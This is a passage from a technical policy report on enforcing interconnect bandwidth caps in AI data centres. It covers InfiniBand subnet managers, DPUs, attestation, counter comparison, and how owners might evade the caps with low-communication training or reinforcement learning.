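NVIDIA could sign the policy itself, since it makes the switches and already signs their firmware. This would be simple to build, but a company would be deciding which of its customers' jobs were legal. A foreign owner might also object to an American company being able to disconnect its servers. If a regulator signed the policy instead, responsibility would be clearer, and NVIDIA would supply only the firmware that checks the signature.

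Under a treaty, the owner and verifier might share control. One simple way to divide a 64-bit M_Key is to give each side a random-looking half:

K = A ⊕ B

Here A is the owner's number, B is the verifier's, and ⊕ compares them bit by bit, giving 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. Neither side can learn K from its own number. But the manager has to reconstruct K before using it, and the owner could then record K from the cable.

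Requiring both the owner and the verifier to sign each policy would be better. Each side would keep its signing key permanently, and no one could use a recorded policy to make a new one. The two sides would have to plan for repairs, because the verifier may not be available when an adapter fails at night. They could let the owner remove a port without the verifier's signature, but require both signatures to add a port or merge two groups.

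### The same test for the DPU

NVIDIA's zero-trust arrangement shuts the server's host out of the DPU, but the server owner's administrators still hold the password to each DPU's management controller. They use a central system to install the DPU's operating system and services. In NVIDIA's example, they connect to that system through one "jump" machine on the management network.

The owner's powers over a genuine DPU differ by task:

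- **Loading firmware:** secure boot should reject low-level firmware without the manufacturer's signature, but the administrators still choose the operating system image, the services and the rules.
- **Leaving restricted mode:** the host can't restore its own access. An administrator with full control of the DPU normally can.
- **Resetting the card:** the administrators can restart it through the management controller or cut the server's power. It then loads whatever configuration they have given it.

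An enforcer would need to control the management controller's password and the central system, or use firmware that accepts only rules signed by an outside party. It would also want the DPU to block traffic after a reset until it has loaded an approved policy. Otherwise, the owner could escape the rules temporarily by resetting the DPU.

Attestation would reveal some of these changes but not others. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*, the measurements an adapter signs include its firmware version, a hash of changeable firmware and a hash of the server maker's firmware configuration. A new rate limit or list of permitted destinations probably wouldn't alter any of these three. NVIDIA's manifest of expected values for its adapters and DPUs covers only measurements that affect the device's security, which don't necessarily include an enforcer's rules.

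If the verifier requested a signed statement once a day, the owner could also remove a rule after one request and restore it before the next. A hash of the current rules wouldn't reveal this. To expose it, the DPU would also have to sign a counter that increased with every rule change and every reset, and that the owner couldn't lower.

### Which devices can attest

Attestation is easier to find in NVIDIA's adapters than in its scale-out switches. The table lists the devices named in NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* and those for which NVIDIA publishes expected measurements in the same documentation series.

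| Device | Role | Attestation | Published measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 | Adapters | Listed | Listed |
| BlueField-3 | DPU | Listed | Listed |
| NVLink 6 switch chip | Scale-up switch | Listed | Not listed |
| Quantum switches | InfiniBand scale-out | Not listed | Not listed |
| Spectrum switches | Ethernet scale-out | Not listed | Not listed |

Quantum and Spectrum may be able to attest even though they are missing from these lists. NVIDIA may document them elsewhere, and its lists don't cover every product with published values. For example, IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* shows an entry for switch firmware beside those for GPUs and adapters in NVIDIA's online service, though that entry is most likely for an NVLink switch. The InfiniBand switch still looks like a poor place to run an attested manager until NVIDIA shows that a verifier can check it.

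A DPU is a more practical choice for now. An enforcer could run the subnet manager on a BlueField-3 without making every scale-out adapter a DPU. But the switches would still apply the partitions, and the verifier would have no signed evidence that their firmware applied them correctly. The verifier could test the switches by sending forbidden packets and checking that none arrived, though altered firmware might behave correctly during a test.

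Other Ethernet switches can use a TPM, a standard security chip that stores and signs measurements of the software, if the manufacturer fits one. A verifier would have to check whether each model has one. It would also have to deal with every switch's configuration, because an Ethernet fabric has no single manager to take over.

### How much of the owner's advantage is built in

InfiniBand requires a central manager but doesn't require the owner to run it. Cloud customers already use networks whose managers they can't control, and Oracle's patent shows that a network can restrict where managers run. The owner therefore controls today's manager mainly because of how companies install and operate the software.

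Moving the manager wouldn't be enough, though. Passwords travel in packets and ports stay open indefinitely because of the protocol and its current firmware, so a regulator would also need changes in the switches and adapters. Those changes would be easier to coordinate than on Ethernet because NVIDIA makes nearly all current InfiniBand equipment, but they would still require a new design, tests, and updates across existing clusters.

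**An owner who cheats secretly gets most of their advantage from software and firmware that a manufacturer could change.** If the owner is openly defiant, possession of the building gives them an advantage that neither a subnet manager nor a DPU can remove. DPUs are currently better at attestation, but InfiniBand needs only one active manager per subnet, so an enforcer would have far fewer policy-setting devices to bring under joint control.

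## What each point can see, and whether it can stop a training run

If the owner and the verifier share control of the switches and adapters, the owner can't secretly change their settings. But a rule can still fail if the devices can't distinguish a training run from permitted work, or if a run can continue within the limits they apply. These problems matter most for an interconnect limit, which relies on training and inference producing different traffic.

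### Choosing a cap

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to Kulp and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed a "Fixed Set", a small group of chips with fast links to each other and no easy way to connect to others. Manufacturers would have had to build that limit into new chips. Scher and Thiergart moved the limit into the networking equipment and calculated how low it should be.

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Its developers mostly trained it on groups of 128 H100s, with one copy of the model per group.

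- **Training:** each group must send and receive about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction.
- **Inference:** 128 H100s can read about 40,000 tokens of users' text a second. At 17 bits per token, this is 85 KB/s.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. To allow for better training methods, Scher and Thiergart assumed that groups could exchange data 100 times less often and compress it 100-fold, which lowers the bandwidth needed for training to 13.1 MB/s. They suggest a cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mbit/s), which would make even training with these methods about 100 times slower.

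The two factors of 100 come from separate experiments. One reduced the frequency of exchanges 500-fold for a model with only 150 million parameters, and another compressed gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that multiplying such results is imprecise and offer the cap as an illustration.

An owner could also give each group different layers of the model, so that the groups pass on intermediate results instead of gradients. This arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, needs much less bandwidth. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 groups working this way under the cap could process 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, compared with about 2.6 million in the original Llama run.

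Loading the Llama model through the cap would take about 75 days, so the proposal would allow a fast connection from time to time, for example once every 48 hours. An owner might use that window to synchronise a secret training run, unless the outbound cap stayed in place, as in the earlier rules for a DPU.

### The experiment with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in July 2026, in a project supervised by Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They used two rented servers, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by 100 Gbit/s Ethernet.

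| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 2–3 GB/s |
| Training with DiLoCo | Usually none, with peaks of 150–200 MB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s |

They tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each server trained its own copy of an 8-billion-parameter model for 500 steps, and then the servers averaged their changes. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the peaks still exceeded the alarm threshold of 1 MB/s.

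A hard cap would also have slowed the DiLoCo run. If that run lasted about as long as the ordinary run, its average traffic was roughly a hundredth of the ordinary run's 2 GB/s, or 20 MB/s. With a cap of 1 MB/s, the exchanges would have taken about 20 times as long as the training.

Image generation came close to the limit at only one request every two seconds. A busy image service would probably exceed it, so a verifier might have to give such services a higher limit and watch them more closely.

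The experiment confirms that training and inference produce very different traffic in simple cases. But the models fitted on one or two GPUs, whereas a commercial service may spread a model over dozens. The meters were also software that the owner could falsify. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of developing AI models.

### Where to put the meter

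The experiment's meters ran only on the servers. A verifier could also read the byte counters in the adapters and switches. The packets' route determines what each counter would miss.

| Meter | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-out adapter | All traffic through that adapter | Traffic inside the rack's scale-up network, and traffic through other adapters |
| Leaf port facing a server | The same traffic, at the other end of the cable | The same, plus direct cables between servers |
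| Spine port | Traffic between leaves | All of the above, plus traffic that stays under one leaf |

Leaf switches can carry far more training traffic than spine switches. In one group of NVIDIA's B300 SuperPOD, 64 servers can all reach each other through their leaf switches. If they train the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier with a ring all-reduce, each server sends about 276 GB per step, so the leaves carry 17.6 TB in total and the spines carry nothing. If two such groups each sum their own gradients and then exchange the totals, the spines carry only 140 GB per step in each direction.

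Spine meters are still useful if the rule treats those 64 servers as one permitted group, because all scale-out traffic leaving the group crosses a spine. The owner could also disconnect most of the cables between the leaves and the spines, so that the verifier would have fewer ports to check.

To measure traffic inside a rack, the verifier would have to rely on the accelerators. Ansari cites a RAND analysis which found that H100s already count the data they send over NVLink and over PCIe, the server's internal bus. A regulator could use these counters, and new logic could cap the traffic under a licence, but this would make the accelerator another enforcement point.

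Hidden radio links are another gap. Scher and Thiergart warn that a 500 Mbit/s connection, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a group to join a distributed training run. They suggest putting each group in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

#### Encrypted traffic

Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its length, so byte counters and caps still work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see this as an advantage because the owner can encrypt everything that passes through a limiter.

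A meter can't distinguish an encrypted answer to a user from an encrypted piece of a gradient, but the direction of the traffic can help tell them apart. In Scher and Thiergart's figures, a group reading prompts receives up to 85 KB/s, while a group writing answers sends about 17 KB/s. In training, each group has to send about as much as it receives. A lower outbound cap would therefore slow training further without affecting most text services. To check the contents, the verifier would need network taps and access to the unencrypted data.

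### Comparing two counters

An adapter and the leaf port at the other end of its cable should count almost the same number of bytes. A verifier could compare the two counts to detect a false report by either device.

Suppose a server sends 20 MB/s, but its owner has altered the adapter to report only 1 MB/s. After a day, the adapter's count is 86 GB and the leaf port's is 1,728 GB. If the owner had altered the leaf switch instead, the adapter would show the higher figure. The verifier doesn't need to know which device was altered, because any large difference is a reason to inspect both.

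An owner could alter both devices so that they agreed. But the packets also have to leave the switch and arrive somewhere, so other counters would record them:

- **Two servers under one leaf:** the owner would have to falsify the counts of both adapters and the leaf switch.
- **Two servers under different leaves:** it would have to falsify both adapters, both leaves and every spine that carried the traffic. A network that spreads packets over many paths could involve dozens of spines.

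Small differences between counts are normal because devices may count packet headers differently and the verifier may not read all the counters at exactly the same moment. Comparing daily totals makes these differences less important. At 1 MB/s, a one-second delay between readings changes the count by 1 MB out of a daily total of 86 GB. With SHARP, switches combine packets, so the total entering a switch no longer matches the total leaving it, but the counts at the two ends of each cable should still agree.

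Comparing the adapters' traffic counts with the switches' can expose a direct cable between two servers, since the adapters would count traffic that no switch port had received. It can't expose a second network with its own undeclared adapters and switches.

If the owner collects all the counts, it can edit both sets before the verifier receives them, so each device would have to sign its own. NVIDIA documents attestation for its adapters but, as far as its lists show, not for its scale-out switches, so only the adapter half of this check may be available on its equipment. On Ethernet, a verifier could require adapters and switches from different manufacturers, so that one compromised supplier couldn't falsify both sets of counts.

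Lucid Computing suggests a similar approach to limiting traffic. Each side could build its own limiter, and the data centre could install the two in series, so the stricter limit would apply.

#### From counting to blocking

A counter can trigger an alarm, but stopping a run requires a device that blocks or delays packets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a modified adapter could do this:

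1. The owner declares which devices may communicate, using a unique identity for each one.
2. The adapter's compliance processor asks an outside authority for permission to send data to the declared recipients.
3. The authority can attach a bandwidth limit or a time limit.
4. The adapter encrypts the data with a key that it shares only with approved recipients.

The time limit would provide an expiry date, which an InfiniBand subnet manager can't enforce once the owner disconnects it. One obstacle is that large cloud companies already have their own systems for configuring and encrypting their networks. The scheme would also have to include switches that use SHARP.

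### A cap for a large model

Sarbakysh and Moskvin compare training with inference using DeepSeek-R1, the 671-billion-parameter model with 1.34 TB of gradients mentioned earlier. The table extends their example to several ways of training, for a group of 72 GPUs that completes a step every 10 seconds.

| Work | Average traffic in each direction |
|---|---|
| Training, with an exchange at every step | 134 GB/s |
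| Training, with an exchange every 500 steps | 268 MB/s |
| Training, every 500 steps, with 100-fold compression | 2.7 MB/s |
| Serving text, at 10,000 tokens a second per GPU and 2 bytes per token | 1.4 MB/s |

The 1 MB/s cap that worked for the small cluster would be too low for this group, even if the group only served text. A cap has to grow with the size of the group, by about 20 KB/s per GPU in this example, and it also has to rise as hardware gets faster.

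This leaves enough bandwidth for training too. Scher and Thiergart calculated that the most economical training needed about 150 times as much bandwidth as inference, but in the table it needs less than twice as much. Most of the change comes from faster inference, because the group of 72 GPUs produces about 17 times as much inference traffic as their group of 128 H100s.

Nobody in these studies trained a model of this size with such rare exchanges and such strong compression, so the 2.7 MB/s may be unattainable without a loss of quality. An enforcer could also require better compression of the permitted text. Scher and Thiergart think each token could probably take up less than one bit. At one bit per token, serving would need only 90 KB/s, and training would again need about 30 times as much. **Whether a cap can stop a large run therefore depends partly on whether developers can compress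 training data more effectively than enforcers can compress permitted traffic.**

### Newer ways to train over slow links

Researchers developed DiLoCo and its successors for ordinary reasons, such as training across several data centres. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four groups of GPUs. When the groups exchanged data every 500 steps, communication took up only 6.9% of the training time. In Scher and Thiergart's reading, the model was slightly worse than a conventionally trained one with exchanges every 125 steps, and worse still with exchanges every 500.

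*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version of DiLoCo that sends one part of the model at a time and continues training while the data travels. It exchanges as much data as DiLoCo but spreads it out, so the peaks that triggered Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alarm would be smaller. Their second alarm, which allows 2 GB an hour, would be harder to avoid, because the 671-billion-parameter run would send about 965 GB an hour at an average of 268 MB/s. The Streaming DiLoCo study simulated how efficiently models of up to 100 billion parameters would use their hardware, but the simulation left out bandwidth limits inside each data centre.

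*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the synchronisation itself by keeping the groups' copies of the model close to each other instead of making them identical at each exchange. The models learned about as well as those trained with DiLoCo, while the GPUs spent less time waiting and the method coped better with failed connections. A verifier therefore can't rely on finding a moment when every group synchronises at once.

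*Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) describes a scheduler for clusters that train models and serve users on the same equipment. The scheduler delays a training exchange if it would disturb users. A cheating owner could use similar scheduling to keep its exchanges below an alarm threshold. If a cluster is allowed to do both training and inference, the verifier couldn't base the cap on inference alone.

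Two papers from November 2026 continue this research. *DistP* (2026) concerns ways to reuse training settings at larger scales, which could reduce the compute needed to try these methods on big models. It cites four other infrequent-communication methods presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026. *LACCO* (2026) combines local training with communication that continues during computation. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) is meant to make distributed runs less vulnerable to failures.

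*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concludes that such research undermines the core premise of interconnect limits. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and think improvements probably won't close the gap between gradients and tokens. The 671-billion-parameter example suggests that the gap remains enormous for ordinary training but could become small for the methods that communicate least. Verifiers would need to review each cap regularly, so a treaty should not fix one number for a decade.

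### Lucid Computing's estimate of a 350-fold slowdown

Lucid Computing estimates that its untested design for limiting racks would make a forbidden training run at least 350 times slower, or make it need at least 350 times as many GPUs. The estimate comes from the same AI-generated analysis as the company's memory figures, and Lucid has a commercial interest in the result because it develops compute-verification systems.

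The estimate applies to the earlier 60-trillion-parameter model, with each rack limited to 1 Gbit/s, or 125 MB/s. The racks can't contact each other directly, and a router sends each incoming request to a random rack.

If the owner used the servers' slower memory as well as the GPUs' fast memory, one copy of the model would fit across 16 racks instead of 36. The slowdown then comes from two sources:

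1. **The cap:** without limits, each rack could process 12,000 tokens a second. Each token requires 30 transfers between racks, 15 forwards and 15 backwards, at about 8 KB each after fourfold compression. This adds up to 2.9 GB/s, about 24 times the cap.
2. **The random router:** only one rack in 16 holds the part of the model that needs a given piece of data. On average, the owner has to send the data 16 times before it reaches a useful rack.

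Multiplying 24 by 16 gives a slowdown of roughly 380-fold. This figure relies on several assumptions that favour the owner, such as no equipment failures and no time lost waiting, and Lucid Computing considers a slowdown of 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold more likely. If two unproven techniques both worked, though, the slowdown could fall to about 140-fold.

Control over which racks share a router matters even more, because an owner who had it could give all the racks behind each router the same part of the model. Every delivery would then reach a rack that could use it, and the slowdown could fall to about 25-fold. In the company's example, a run on 10,000 racks would take about three months instead of four years. The company therefore recommends that auditors assign racks to routers at random and reassign them periodically. After each change, the owner would need 30 to 70 hours per rack to move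 its training data through the cap.

The estimate doesn't cover models that fit in one rack, and the cap might hardly slow them. By Lucid Computing's own figures, training the 671-billion-parameter model takes about 5.4 TB of memory, which fits easily in a rack's 13.5 TB of fast memory. With DiLoCo and an exchange every 500 steps, each rack would have to send 268 MB/s on average. Sending 4 bits per value instead of 16, as Streaming DiLoCo does, would cut this to 67 MB/s, well under the cap of 125 MB/s. Random routing wouldn't help much either, because every rack would need the same update.

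The design might therefore prevent the training of a model much larger than today's, but it would not stop all training. A lower cap would cover more runs. Lucid Computing chose 1 Gbit/s partly to allow for services that handle many images, so a cap for text-only services could be far lower.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a training program uses their scores to improve the model. Generating the attempts can take most of the computing power, and it produces the same kind of traffic as serving users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that interconnect limits may not work against reinforcement learning.

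An owner could generate the attempts in the capped groups and train the model in a small cluster elsewhere. The capped groups would send out text, which the cap allows, and occasionally receive an updated model. At 1.4 MB/s, sending a full 671-billion-parameter model at 1 byte per parameter takes more than five days. But some methods, such as LoRA, train only a small fraction of a model's weights. If the owner changed 1% of the weights and sent 2 bytes for each, an update would take about 2.6 hours. Between updates, the capped groups would generate attempts with an outdated model, and it is uncertain how much this would reduce the quality of the training.

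Other kinds of development also fit within the limits. Scher and Thiergart point out that companies might one day spend most of their training budget on generating synthetic training data, which is inference. Companies also use many chips for experiments, and small experiments can run inside one group.

Stopping reinforcement learning would probably require stricter checks than a cap:

- **Account for the computing power:** the verifier could check that the declared service uses almost all of a group's computing power or memory. If it could account for 95% of 10,000 GPUs, the owner would have the equivalent of at most 500 for secret work.
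- **Erase the memory:** the verifier could clear the servers every few minutes and reload only the approved model. Even a 3 GB piece of a secret model takes about 36 minutes to send at 1.4 MB/s, so the owner couldn't finish loading it.
- **Repeat the computations more exactly:** the verifier could allow far fewer mismatches in audits like those that accompany network taps. If the owner could hide only one token in 10,000, it would have to discard nearly everything the secret model generated.

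Each of these three checks has difficulties. Memory, for example, is hard to erase completely. A switch can't do any of them because it has no access to what the accelerators store or compute. A DPU can inspect the host's memory, but it would also need access to the accelerators' memory, where the model usually is.
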